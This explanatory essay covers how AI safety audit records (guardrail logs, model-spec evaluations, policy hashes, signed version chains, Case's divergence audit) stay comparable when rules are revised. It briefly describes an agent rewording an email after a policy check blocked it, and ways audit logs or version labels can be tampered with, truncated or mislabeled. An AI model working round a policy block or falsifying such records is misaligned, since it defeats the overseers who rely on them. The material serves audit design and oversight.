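# Keeping AI safety audit records comparable when the rules behind them are revised

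## How a safety record depends on the rule behind it

An AI safety audit checks what an AI system did against a written rule and records the result. A company might run a language model as an *agent*, a program that takes actions such as querying a database or sending an email, and keep a log that marks each action as a pass or a fail. Developers keep similar records when they test whether a new model behaves as their published guidelines require. Auditors, customers and regulators later read these records to learn whether a system followed its rules and whether it does so more often than it used to. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao pointed out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that the article does not specify which records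 would show whether a given claim about a system is true.

The rules behind safety records are texts that their maintainers revise. OpenAI changed its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section, deleted guidance and copy edits among the changes. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes. The new text also uses the name GPT where the old one had "the assistant", as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A failed check from July and a passed check from November may therefore rest on different wording, different content or both. Whether the two results can sensibly go in one series depends on whether the two versions count as the same rule.

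### What an audit record holds

An *audit record* stores the case, the verdict, the rule version and the judge. The *judge* is the person, program or language model that reads the rule and the case and returns the verdict. A *rule version* is one dated state of a rule document, together with everything the document refers to at that time. For example, if a rule mentions a list of approved recipients in a separate file, that list is part of the rule version.

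Published designs for such records overlap a good deal. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a *policy decision point*, a service that an agent must consult before each action. The service answers ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL (a person has to agree first) and stores the input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the entry to the request. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a minimal record with the policy's name and version, an actor, a time, signatures and a reference to the previous entry. In Brömme's sample entry, a human analyst approves a step by a repair agent under policy AI-GOV-07, version 1.3. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) is more detailed and includes in the record the specific clauses that produced the decision. This detail is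 worth storing when rules change, because an auditor can then see at once whether a revision changed any of those clauses.

Neither Shaw's list of fields nor Brömme's includes a separate field for the judge. This hardly matters in an approval record, where the person who approves is the judge, but it matters more when a model does the judging. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a record should not use "verified" as a label on its own, but should also identify the validator, its evidence and its separation from the actor. Brömme similarly argues that audit agents, which are AI systems that check other agents' records, can be misconfigured or manipulated like any other agent, so their findings also need supporting evidence.

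A verdict also does not show whether the action happened. Shaw sent 155,946 requests to the decision point while deliberately breaking parts of the system around it. In 287 cases the system stored a decision but the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline. Some roles in that system run in an observing mode, where the service stores DENY but the action goes ahead. A count of denials therefore gives neither the number of harmful actions that happened nor the number that the system stopped.

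### The verdict as a function

One line expresses what the verdict depends on:

*v* = *J*(rule, case)

Here *v* is the verdict. In the simplest setting it is either "pass" or "flag", though some systems add a third value for cases that can't be decided from the record. *Case* is the action or output being judged, with its relevant context. *Rule* is the rule version, including its lists and definitions. *J* is the judge, which takes a rule and a case and returns a verdict. It includes the model or program that reads them, its instructions and any cut-off score. A change in the case, the rule or the judge can change *v* even if the other two stay the same.

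Two auditors who see the same action but different histories leading up to it are judging different cases. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. A log with only those two actions looks clean. But the agent had first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked. It then rewrote the message and got a person's approval on the second attempt. An auditor without those steps cannot tell whether the agent sent the email in the ordinary way or worked around the policy.

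The rule, too, is usually more than one sentence. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split OpenAI's August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a precondition (when the rule applies) and a postcondition (what the model must then do). They found that the bare statement of a rule was often not enough to interpret it, so they attached to each rule the relevant definitions, exceptions and worked examples from elsewhere in the document. An edit to one of those examples can change what a rule requires even if the rule's own sentence stays the same.

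A clear real example of *J* is a filter model that OpenAI released in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning, so a developer can edit the policy and the new wording applies at the next call. Engineers train older safety classifiers on thousands of examples that people have labeled under some policy, without giving the classifier the policy. In the notation above, the rule is then inside *J*. If the company edits its policy document without retraining the classifier, the verdicts stay the same, and a record that names the new version cites a text that played no part in the verdict. OpenAI adds that such classifiers, given tens of thousands of good labels, can still outperform the model that takes the policy as input, so auditors will probably encounter both kinds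 for some time.

The cut-off score is also part of the judge. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a grading model scores each response for compliance from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe use the median of five scores because a language model may score the same response differently on another run. Only a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. If the cut-off had been 5, every response with a median of 5 would have passed without any change to the Model Spec.

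### Three kinds of rule document, and who applies them

A *guardrail policy* governs what an agent may do, or what a filter lets through, in a particular deployment. Its rules tend to be short and concrete, such as "tool X requires prior user approval", an example from Nian and colleagues. A program can often apply such a rule because the verdict depends on fields in the record, such as the tool's name or the presence of an approval. Shaw's decision point evaluates each policy in two separate engines and gives no decision if their results differ. When a rule needs interpretation, as "no customer data" does because customer data must first be recognized, a filter model such as gpt-oss-safeguard can read the policy instead. Many systems also send some cases to a person. Shaw's system does this through REQUIRE_APPROVAL, and the runtime firewall that Nian and colleagues report on does it through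 a "pending" status.

A *model spec* describes how a model should behave across all the requests it receives. Under one clause of OpenAI's, the assistant "must strive to follow all applicable instructions when producing a response". Guo and Wolfe test that clause with a bot whose developer allows it to answer only in a single haiku. When a user asks for three to choose from, the compliant answer contains one. A grading model judges the response using the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in this scenario. People also label sample responses as compliant or not, and the researchers investigate wherever the human label and the model's verdict differ.

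A *constitution* sets out the values and character that a developer intends for a model. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* "the final authority on our vision for Claude". It relies more on principles than on fixed rules, but it has some hard constraints. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) cites a ban on help with bioweapons as an example. It also reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to create synthetic data and rank responses. Much of the constitution's effect therefore comes before there is any action to log. A grading model or a person can still check a finished response against it, which produces an audit record like the others.

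### Four versions of one rule

Suppose a company's guardrail policy has a rule about customer data. In this rule, a *processor* is an outside firm that handles data on the company's behalf.

| Version | Text of the rule | Approved list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent must not send customer data outside the company, except to processors on the approved list. | Original |
| 2 | Except to processors on the approved list, an agent must not send customer data outside the company. | Original |
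| 3 | Except to processors on the approved list, an agent should avoid sending customer data outside the company. | Original |
| 4 | An agent must not send customer data outside the company, except to processors on the approved list. | Original plus three names |

The company's agents take 1,000 actions a month, and under version 1 the judge flags 60 of them, or 6%. Some of those flags may be mistakes. The firewall that Nian and colleagues describe misjudged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the judge had the same error rate on harmless actions and missed no violations, about 11 of its 60 flags would be wrong.

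Version 2 has the same words as version 1 in a different order. Version 3 has a weaker verb, and Xie and colleagues warn that rule documents rely on such distinctions between "may", "must" and "should". Version 4 has the same text as version 1, yet it permits sends to three firms that version 1 ruled out. We can't say which of the four are the same rule until someone states what the comparison is for.

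The company may need to prove which version of the rule was in force when an agent acted. Suppose that in March, under version 1, the judge flagged a file that an agent had sent to an analytics firm, and that this firm is one of the three names on the longer list. An auditor who looks up the rule today finds the same wording as in March, sees the firm on the list, and concludes that the flag was an error, although it was correct under the list in force in March. For this purpose all four versions are different, and the record has to identify exactly which one applied.

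Zhao includes this requirement in the definition of an auditable claim, which must name the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. In Zhao's worked case, version 3 of a policy named P-7 requires a person to use the company's authorization server to approve each external email that has an attachment. One email in March has only a confirmation from the agent's chat window, which contradicts the claim that all such emails met the policy. The same email would have passed under a version that accepted chat confirmations, so the claim applies only to version 3.

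Counting violations over time has a looser requirement. The company needs *comparable records*, meaning records whose verdicts it can count in one series without the rule change itself producing a difference. If 12 of the 60 flagged sends went to the three firms that later joined the list, identical behavior under version 4 yields 48 flags, and the rate falls from 6% to 4.8%. Versions 1 and 4 therefore count as different rules here, even though their text is identical. Versions 1 and 2 can share a series as long as the change in word order doesn't affect the judge's verdicts. Whether version 3 can join them depends on how the judge interprets "should avoid". A strict reader would still flag all 60, and a lenient one might allow any send with a plausible reason.

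Suppose a compliance officer, under version 1, approved a weekly transfer to a payroll processor on the list. Brömme would count the stored approval as evidence only if others can separately verify who gave it, with what authority and scope, for how long and under which policy version. If they can, the approval can stand under versions 2 to 4, because none of them forbids a transfer that version 1 allowed. Refusals are less durable. If the officer refused a transfer to the analytics firm under version 1, the reason for that refusal no longer applies under version 4. An approval can also lose its basis, as it would have if the company had removed the payroll processor from the list, even though the text of the rule was back to its original form. The officer needs to know whether the new version still allows what the old one allowed, which is a weaker relation than sameness and runs in one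 direction only.

*Rule identity* is the relation that holds between two rule versions when they count as the same rule for a stated purpose. Four accounts of it are available:

- Two versions are the same rule if their text is the same, which a computer can check by comparing hashes, short fingerprints of the files.
- Two versions are the same rule if the edit between them leaves in place whatever the keepers of the rule have declared must stay fixed, an approach that Case (2026) formalizes in *Operational Identity*.
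- Two versions are the same rule if they mean the same, that is, if they require, permit and exempt the same things in whatever words.
- Two versions are the same rule if they lead to the same decisions on the same cases.

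## Same text, same rule: hashes and exact version matching

On the strictest account of rule identity, two versions are the same rule only if their bytes match. The main advantage of this test is that it requires no interpretation. An auditor hashes the version a record refers to, hashes the archived policy, and compares the results. A company and a regulator will get the same result even if they disagree about what the rule means, and either can repeat the calculation years later. If someone changes "must not" to "should not" in the archived policy, its hash changes too, so the next comparison reveals the edit.

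Byte matching also errs in a fairly safe direction, as long as the hash covers everything the verdict depended on. If two records share the same rule and judge, their verdicts can differ only because of the case or randomness in the judge. An auditor who pools only records with matching hashes will lose some useful comparisons, but won't mistake a change of rule for a change in behavior.

### From a policy file to a hash

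Two copies of a policy can differ in ways that no reader would care about, such as indentation or the order in which a program writes out the fields. Most systems therefore put the file into a canonical form before hashing it. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one for JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields. Their procedure has four steps:

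1. Remove the spaces and line breaks between elements.
2. Write each number and string in one fixed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5.
3. Sort the field names, including those inside nested objects.
4. Encode the result as UTF-8, a standard way of turning characters into bytes.

The procedure keeps the order of items in a list and the exact characters in a string. A rule's text is normally a string, so an extra space after a comma still changes the hash. The hashes also differ if one program stores an accented letter as a single character and another stores it as a letter plus a separate accent.

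Even exact matching takes a little judgment, because someone has to choose what the canonical form ignores. HL7's *Canonical Resource Management Infrastructure Implementation Guide*, which covers health data, recommends a form that leaves out metadata that changes during routine management and keeps the "substantive content". A form that ignores too much can give different content the same hash. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a tool that checks coding agents' actions against a local policy before the actions run. Its adapter for one agent joined the parts of a command with spaces before hashing, which erased the boundaries between them, so a command that prints "a b" got the same hash as one that prints "ab".

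The next step is the hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Barker writes in an early edition of the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* that any change to the input will "with a very high probability" give a different result. The size of the edit doesn't visibly affect how much the result changes, so deleting a comma and deleting an exception both produce a string that looks unrelated to the old one.

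Some systems shorten the hash. InvarLock, a tool that evaluates models against numerical limits, keeps only the first 16 digits, or 64 bits. This is enough to prevent accidental matches, since the chance that any two of 1,000 policy versions share a shortened hash is about 3 in 100 trillion. It gives less protection against someone who writes both versions. They could generate harmless variants of a strict policy and a lenient one, and expect to find a matching pair after roughly 2³² (about four billion) attempts, which is feasible on one computer. With the full hash, this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

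### Signatures and chained log entries

A hash identifies a text but doesn't show who adopted it. For that, the keeper of the rules signs the version with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, use this for a model that reads a person's diaries and messages. The owner's policy on how the model may use them must not change just because a diary entry contains a sentence like "I should agree". Each policy version has this form:

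*P*ᵥ = (*v*, *H*(*P*ᵥ₋₁), purposes, rules, disclosure, revision)

Here *v* is the version number and *H*(*P*ᵥ₋₁) is the hash of the previous version. The owner signs the whole object. A program that receives a new version checks the owner's key and that the new version follows the one it last accepted. Replacing version 2 later would break the link from version 3, which still contains the old hash. Alpay and Alpay prove that, if the checking program works correctly, an attacker who gets past these checks must have either forged a signature or found two inputs with the same hash.

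Log entries can form a chain in the same way:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

In Zhou's tool, each entry includes the decision, the time, the rule that matched, a hash of the action, a hash of the policy in force and the hash of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 40 from deny to allow, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. To hide the edit, that person would have to recompute every later entry and replace every copy that others hold. For any later receipt, the tool copies the policy hash from the original entry instead of recomputing it from the current policy file. When Zhou swapped the policy file after a decision, the check failed, as it should have. Sharif's draft *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) proposes a similar chain as a common log format for agents.

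A well-known gap in a chain is that someone can delete the newest entries and the remaining ones will still fit together. Zhou tested this with a log of 600 entries and a separately stored checkpoint taken at entry 400. The checkpoint exposed a cut to 350 entries but missed a cut to 550. A company that wants auditors to trust its recent records therefore has to frequently give checkpoints to someone else.

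### Three designs that fix the version in advance

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running language models, lets developers check a model's answers against a policy written as logical rules. According to AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application*, a developer tests a draft, retrieves the hash of its definition, and must include that hash in the request to save a version. If a colleague has edited the draft since the test, the hash no longer matches. The saved version gets a number and cannot be modified, so "version 3" in a record always means the same definition. A guardrail must also refer to a numbered version, and a reference to the policy without a number returns an error.

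The definition includes the rules and descriptions of the terms they use. In AWS's sample policy, an employee is eligible for parental leave if they work full-time and have been employed for more than 12 months. Under a separate description, "full-time" is true when a user mentions working 40 or more hours per week. If someone changed 40 to 35, the logical rule would stay the same, but the answer for an employee who works 36 hours could change. The definition's hash would change as well.

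InvarLock starts from a preset policy, applies any overrides, and stores the final settings in its report. InvarLock's *Policy Provenance & Digest* tells auditors to recompute the digest from those settings and the ordered list of overrides. If the result doesn't match, they should treat the evidence as stale or tampered with and run the evaluation again. Reordering the overrides changes the digest. If two overrides set the same limit, reordering them can also change the final settings, but the new settings would change the digest by themselves. When the final settings are identical, the list only shows how the engineers arrived at them. Because the list contains file paths, moving an override file to another folder also changes the digest, even though every limit stays the same.

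Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, extend the idea to the judge. They seal the records of agents that answer questions with citations, then check whether each cited passage supports the claim. Before the evaluation, they hash the judge's settings, which include a word-overlap threshold of 0.5, rules for numbers, names and dates, and 23 contradictory pairs such as red and blue. They store the correct labels separately and join them to the records only after the trace is frozen. Any change to the threshold, prompt, tool definitions or model version requires a new manifest (the file that identifies the run's settings) and a fresh test. Without these steps, a researcher could look at the results, lower the threshold, and present the better score as the outcome of the original rule.

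Hu and colleagues also tested their checks by moving claims, sources and execution records from one run to another. The checks caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. This strongly suggests that a later reader can recover which evidence and settings belonged to a verdict, provided the program recorded them accurately at the time.

### The four versions under a hash of the text

The customer-data rule shows where exact matching goes wrong. Suppose first that the company hashes only the text of the rule. Compared with version 1, the results are:

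| Version | Hash of the text | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (exception moved to the front) | Different | The same |
| 3 ("should avoid") | Different | Possibly more |
| 4 (three more approved firms) | Same | More |

Version 2 is a *false split*, meaning that the hashes differ although the two versions require the same thing. If the company starts a new series at every new hash, it can't compare the months before and after an edit that changed no obligation. JSON canonicalization doesn't help, because it leaves the sentence unchanged. An engineer could write a canonical form for English that always puts exceptions last, but would then have to decide which rewrites preserve meaning, and exact matching was attractive because it avoided that decision.

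The hashes also show only that versions 2 and 3 differ from version 1. An auditor has to read the texts to find out that one edit moved a phrase and the other weakened an obligation.

Version 4 is a *false merge*, because one hash covers two versions that permit different things. This is probably the more dangerous fault. An auditor who sees the matching hash has one more reason to dismiss the correct March flag as an error, and the fall from 60 flags to 48 looks like better behavior under a constant rule.

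Alpay and Alpay prove a general result that explains why a better hash function wouldn't help. They imagine two worlds with the same signed statement and the same keys, but the statement is true in only one of them. A program that reads only the signed statement must give the same result in both. Similarly, if the approved list is outside the hashed file, a program that reads only the file can't distinguish the shorter list from the longer one.

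### Hashing everything the rule refers to

The obvious fix is to include the approved list in the hash. Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for applying written policies in software, already works this way. Its *Bundles* page explains that a signed bundle contains both policy files and data files, with a hash of each. If the approved list is a data file in the bundle, version 4 will have a different hash from version 1. The page also gives frequent data updates as a reason for using bundles. Lists like this one may well change more often than the sentences that refer to them, so the fix addresses a common problem.

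A verdict depends on more than the list, so to rule out false merges, the company should also hash the definition of "customer data" and the judge's prompt, cut-off score and model identifier. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026), a prototype for records of agents that communicate with each other, does part of this. One signed hash covers the test inputs, thresholds and expected observations for each type of test, and another covers the settings that all runs share, including the model configuration.

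This repair inevitably makes false splits more common. If two versions already have different text, adding more material to the hash can't make them match, so version 2 stays separate from version 1. Each added component also creates new ways for records to split. For example, sorting the approved list alphabetically changes the hash even though the same firms remain approved, because both Open Policy Agent and the JSON scheme preserve the order of lists. (An engineer could avoid this particular split by storing the firms as field names, which both systems sort.) Correcting a typo in the judge's prompt changes the hash just as rewriting the prompt does.

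Suppose that over a year the company rewords the rule twice, updates the list five times, edits the judge's prompt four times and changes the judge's model three times, never two at once. A hash of the rule's text alone divides the year into three periods, while a hash of all four components divides it into 15. With 12,000 actions a year and periods of equal length, that means 4,000 actions per period in the first case and 800 in the second. If the flag rate really falls from 6% to 4.8% between two periods of 4,000 actions, the fall is about 2.4 times the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a difference. Between two periods of 800, the same fall is about one standard error, so an auditor couldn't distinguish it from chance. But the longer periods mix records from before and after changes to the list and the judge, so comparing them may mislead.

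Bookkeeping alone can separate records made under the same rule. In Alpay and Alpay's design, the hashed object includes the version number and the previous version's hash. If the owner tries a new policy for a month and then restores the old one exactly, the restored version gets a new hash. This helps prove the order of events, but it makes the hash unsuitable for checking whether the rules are the same. Open Policy Agent's bundles can include a revision label, such as a code commit's identifier. A new label changes the hash of the file that holds it even if no policy or data file has changed. Case describes the same fault in version fields that increase with every textual edit, because they separate records that the rule's keepers have declared to be under one rule.

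Designers can reduce this problem by storing several hashes instead of one. Open Policy Agent's signature has a separate hash for each file, so an auditor can see that the list changed and the rule text didn't. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (2024) separates two counters in a signed policy record. The *version* increases when the policy's meaning changes. The *epoch* increases when the keeper only extends the policy's validity period, leaving the policy and its version unchanged. This removes one class of false splits. It doesn't help with version 2, because rewording changes the policy text and therefore its hash. Someone would still have to decide that the rewording is harmless.

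### What a matching hash leaves open

Even a hash of every file can miss a change to the rule. A model identifier is only a name, so the hash stays the same if the provider updates the model behind it. A rule that permits transfers "allowed by data protection law" changes when the law changes, even if every file in the company's archive stays the same.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the judge used the policy in question. *ReplayAudit* (2026) makes this point about companies that train models for clients. The company commits to a hashed record of every training step, but the client still has to repeat some steps to find out whether the records are true. If *k* of *N* steps are bad and the auditor repeats *s* of them, chosen at random after the company has fixed the records, the chance of finding at least one bad step is:

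1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*)

C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. The same calculation applies to a safety log if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same case. If 10 of a month's 1,000 entries have verdicts that don't follow from the stated rule, an auditor who rejudges 100 entries has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

An intact record can still contain a wrong verdict. Hu and colleagues ran a simple word-matching judge on 20 claims, 11 of which the cited passages didn't support. It accepted eight of those 11, while a stricter judge accepted none of them on the same evidence. Signed records can also contradict each other. Zhou created validly signed receipts whose contents contradicted the log entries they referred to, for example by giving a different decision. The checking program accepted five kinds of contradiction until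 Zhou added a direct comparison of the fields.

These limits are manageable when the company needs to prove which text was in force when an agent acted. It can hash the policy with its lists, sign each version and keep checkpoints with an outside party. It can then replay an old request against the right policy, as *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) does by tying the request to the old policy hash. Tracking trends is harder. If the hashes of the text, the lists and the judge's settings all match, there is good reason to put two records in one series, provided the judge used those files and nothing outside them changed. Different hashes show only that something in the files changed, and a person or a further test has to establish whether the change mattered.

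## Same declared rule: identity set by whoever keeps the rules

Different hashes show that a rule's text changed, but not whether the edit made it a new rule. On another account of rule identity, the rule's keeper decides this, provided the keeper stated beforehand which feature must stay fixed. Two versions are the same rule if the edit left that feature unchanged. The keeper is whoever has authority to revise the document, such as a compliance department for a guardrail policy or OpenAI for its Model Spec.

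The keeper has to declare which versions count as the same rule before seeing the results, because it often has an interest in them. If the company in the customer-data example could decide afterwards, it could call the version with the longer approved list the same rule and report the lower flag rate as an improvement. If the revision had raised the rate, the company could have called it a new rule and started a new series.

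### Fixed content or fixed structure

Case (2026), in *Referential Regimes*, writes a version of a rule as a pair (*N*, *S*), where *N* is the normative content, or what the rule requires, and *S* is the structure, such as the division into sections. Two versions that differ only in structure, (*N*, *S*) and (*N*, *S*′), are the same rule under *content-fixed* identity but different rules under *structure-fixed* identity. Neither basis is always stricter than the other. As Case points out in *Operational Identity*, an amendment that changes the requirement but keeps the sections breaks content-fixed identity and preserves structure-fixed identity.

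Structure-fixed identity helps people maintain cross-references, since a citation of section 4(b) stops working when the sections change, but it is a poor basis for counting violations. All four versions of the customer-data rule are a single sentence in the same place in the policy, so a structure-fixed keeper would treat them as one rule, including the version with "should avoid". A content-fixed keeper would treat versions 1 and 2 as the same rule, and version 3 as a different one if its weaker verb requires less.

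Whether version 4, with its longer approved list, is still the same rule depends on what the keeper counts as content. Case proposes a table of which kinds of change preserve or break each kind of identity, and in it a change in where a rule applies is neutral for rules on either basis. A keeper who treats the list as part of where the rule applies could therefore call version 4 the same rule, but one who treats it as part of what the rule permits could not. A declaration meant for trend counts should say that the lists belong to the content, because only that choice keeps version 4 out of the earlier series.

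In practice, the keeper needs to state which kinds of change break the rule's identity and keep a history that labels every edit by kind. Two versions are the same declared rule if a chain of non-breaking edits connects them. If a company abandons a rule and later restores its exact text, no such chain connects the original to the restored version, because abandoning and restoring the rule both broke its identity. For records from before and after to share a series, the keeper has to add a direct link between the two versions to the history.

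### Major and minor version numbers

A two-part version number is a compact way to store such a declaration. The keeper raises the first part, the *major* number, when an edit makes a new rule, and the second part, the *minor* number, when it does not. Software engineers use a similar convention to tell other programmers whether an update will break programs that depend on theirs. For the customer-data rule, with content-fixed identity and the approved list counted as content, the numbers would be:

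| Version | Edit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 1.0 |
| 2 | Exception moved to the front | 1.1 |
| 3 | "Must not" weakened to "should avoid" | 2.0 |
| 4 | "Must not" restored, three firms added | 3.0 |

An auditor can now pool the records from 1.0 and 1.1 without reading either text, which a hash would not have allowed. But this works only if the keeper has said what kind of change raises each part of the version number. Brömme's sample approval record refers to version 1.3 of a policy, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell whether the three revisions since 1.0 fixed typos or added exceptions.

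The gain may also be small. In the earlier example, hashing everything divided a year into 15 periods of 800 actions each. Declaring both rewordings minor leaves 13 periods of about 920, because most of the splits came from the list and the judge, which a decision about wording doesn't affect.

The version number also doesn't show whether a change made a rule stricter or more lenient. The change from 1.1 to 2.0 made the customer-data rule more lenient, but making it stricter would also have produced 2.0. A company that wants to reuse old approvals needs to know the direction of the change, so it has to record that separately.

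### Checking the software against the declaration

A company may declare which versions of a rule count as the same rule while its software groups them differently. Case designed an audit to find such differences. An ordinary consistency check would miss them, because software that always treats a reworded rule as new is consistent. The system can apply an undeclared definition of sameness even when every log entry is correct.

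The audit has four steps:

1. Collect the versions of the rule and the labeled history of edits.
2. Apply the keeper's declaration to the labels and group the versions that non-breaking edits connect.
3. Pick a mechanism in the software, such as a version field, and find what depends on it. Relevant outcomes include which identifier the software gives a rule and whether it links one version to another. Group the versions that get the same outcomes.
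4. Look for two versions that are in one declared group but get different outcomes.

Case calls such a pair a *divergence witness*. In symbols, it is a pair (*r*, *s*) with

*r* ~ *s* and *T*(*r*) ≠ *T*(*s*)

where *r* ~ *s* means that the keeper's declaration makes *r* and *s* the same rule, and *T* is the list of outcomes that the software gives a version. One such pair is enough to fail the mechanism.

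Two restrictions keep the audit from failing every system. The auditor can examine only mechanisms that exist in the software, since one can always invent a function that distinguishes any two records. The auditor must also ignore record identifiers, because each stored version has its own, even when two versions express the same rule.

Software fails the test if it splits what the keeper declared to be one rule, but it can pass if it merges what the keeper declared to be two. Case allows this because a second mechanism may still distinguish the merged versions, whereas no other mechanism can undo a split. This is sensible for testing one field at a time, but in safety logs merging is the more dangerous error, and the test can miss it. Suppose the company declares content-fixed identity and its dashboard groups flags by section number. Versions 1 and 3 then share a series despite the weaker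 verb, and the dashboard passes. Case acknowledges an example of this kind but puts merging faults outside the audit's scope. The company would need a second check to confirm that something in the system keeps the records separate for each pair of versions declared different.

### One rule split into three

Case's main example is a reporting rule that reviewers use to judge a regulatory filing by an AI agent. The system holds the original rule and two other versions. The *renumbered version* adds subsections and changes the section numbers without changing what the rule requires. The *editorial revision* rewords one sentence of the original for clarity and leaves the content and sections unchanged. The keeper has declared content-fixed identity, so all three count as the same rule.

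The software has a field called ruleTextVersion, which goes up whenever the stored text changes. This is harmless if the field only helps a reviewer find the right text. In the example, though, the application also ties the rule's identifier to it. After each edit the application issues a new identifier, refuses to link the new text to the old one, and directs later citations to the new rule. The groupings are as follows, with a shared letter meaning the same rule:

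| Version | Content-fixed (declared) | Structure-fixed | Applied by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | A |
| Renumbered version | A | B | B |
| Editorial revision | A | A | C |

The original and the renumbered version form a divergence witness, so the field fails the audit. If agents violated the rule once under each of its three texts, a reviewer searching for repeated violations would find three rules with one violation each.

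An auditor needs more than that pair to tell whether the software follows structure-fixed identity, because that basis separates the pair too. The editorial revision rules it out, since structure-fixed identity would keep that revision with the original, but the software separates them. On these three records, the software applies the same-text account of rule identity, although the keeper has declared a different one.

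Case describes three possible repairs:

- **Change the software.** The version field stays for display and history, but the application stops using it to assign identifiers. All three texts then belong to one rule, as declared.
- **Declare structure-fixed identity.** The software still needs work, because the field must stop responding to editorial revisions. The renumbered version becomes a separate rule.
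- **Declare text-fixed identity.** The software can stay as it is. The keeper has to argue that exact wording is the right basis and state which kinds of edit break it.

The audit doesn't determine which option to use. For a company that counts violations, changing the software is best because it keeps one series and still stores the exact text behind each verdict. If the keeper had responded to the misleading pair by picking the structure-fixed declaration without changing the software, the fault would have remained.

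### Three verdicts, and how a pass can lapse

The audit returns PASS if the mechanism splits no declared group and FAIL if the auditor finds a divergence witness. It returns INDETERMINATE if the auditor can't decide, for example because an edit has no label, nobody can verify the label, or the company won't disclose how the software assigns identifiers. Case expects privacy, security and trade secrets to cause many of these verdicts and insists that they are not passes. Otherwise, a company that passes on four mechanisms and withholds six could report that its audit found no failures.

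A PASS can also lapse without any change to the records or the software. Case's proof uses three records and an empty history. Suppose a company has three customer-data policies, A, B and C, from different offices, and no record of how they are related. Because no edits connect them, each is a separate declared rule. The software gives each policy its own identifier, so no declared rule is split across identifiers, and the verdict is PASS.

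An archivist then finds two old change notes showing that B is a rewording of A and C is a renumbering of B. Both edits preserve content, so the declaration joins A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C. The software still gives A and C different identifiers, so the pair is now a divergence witness and the verdict becomes FAIL.

If the versions, the declaration and the software's treatment stay fixed, adding history can merge declared groups but never divide them. New entries can therefore create a divergence witness but can't remove one. An auditor who reports a PASS should state which history it covers and repeat the audit when that history grows.

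### When a keeper calls a real change editorial

The main objection to this account is that whoever keeps the rules also decides how to label each change. Readers of OpenAI's release notes, for example, have to trust that the changes listed as copy edits really are copy edits. If the company in the customer-data example labels the move from "must not" to "should avoid" a copy edit, versions 1 and 3 count as the same declared rule. A lenient judge flags fewer sends under the softer wording, and the company can present the drop as progress under a constant rule.

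Case's audit does not catch this, because one of its preconditions is that every label accurately names the change. It can even fail software that works properly, since giving version 3 a new identifier would split a declared group. The obvious fix would then be to merge the two versions. An auditor with reason to doubt the label should instead return INDETERMINATE, because Case holds that a comparison with an unreliable declared grouping provides no evidence about the software.

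A single false label can affect many comparisons, because if each version counts as the same rule as the one before it, they all count as the same rule. If a rule has ten versions and the only real change is between the fifth and the sixth, labeling that change editorial makes all ten one rule. Each of the first five versions then wrongly counts as the same as each of the last five, which makes 25 mistaken pairs.

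More careful definitions of the labels help only partly. Case used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to work out what happens to a rule under *refinement*, an edit that adds detail or structure. If the definition allows only refinements that preserve what the rule requires, content-fixed identity always survives. If it also allows refinements that alter requirements, some preserve that identity and others don't, so the label is not enough to tell whether the rule is still the same. Similarly, the keeper can define an "editorial" edit as one that changes no requirement, but someone still has to compare the two texts to judge whether a given edit fits.

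The labels would be easier to dispute if the log recorded who assigned them. *Neutral Substrates* (Case, 2026) recommends that shared records store contested claims as attributed assertions, written Asserts(*x*, *φ*), where *x* is the source and *φ* is the claim. The log would then contain "the compliance officer asserted on May 3 that version 3 is an editorial revision" instead of a bare field marked "editorial". A regulator who disagrees can add a contrary assertion, and both parties can keep using the same verdicts and texts. Later readers can see that the continuity of the series rests on a particular person's judgment, although the log doesn't settle who is right.

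The audit also depends on what the company discloses about its software. A company may leave a mechanism off its list, or disclose that a version field helps reviewers find texts but not that the field also determines identifiers. Even with a complete list, an auditor can miss an outcome that depends on two fields together, such as an identifier built from a rule's section number and its language. Case shows that in all three situations the audit cannot establish that it was complete, though one later counterexample can refute that claim.

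Case hasn't tried the audit on a deployed record system, so it's unclear how often companies could supply the labels and disclosures it needs. Even a perfect result would show only that the software follows the declaration, not that the declaration was well chosen.

### Duties to publish and justify revisions

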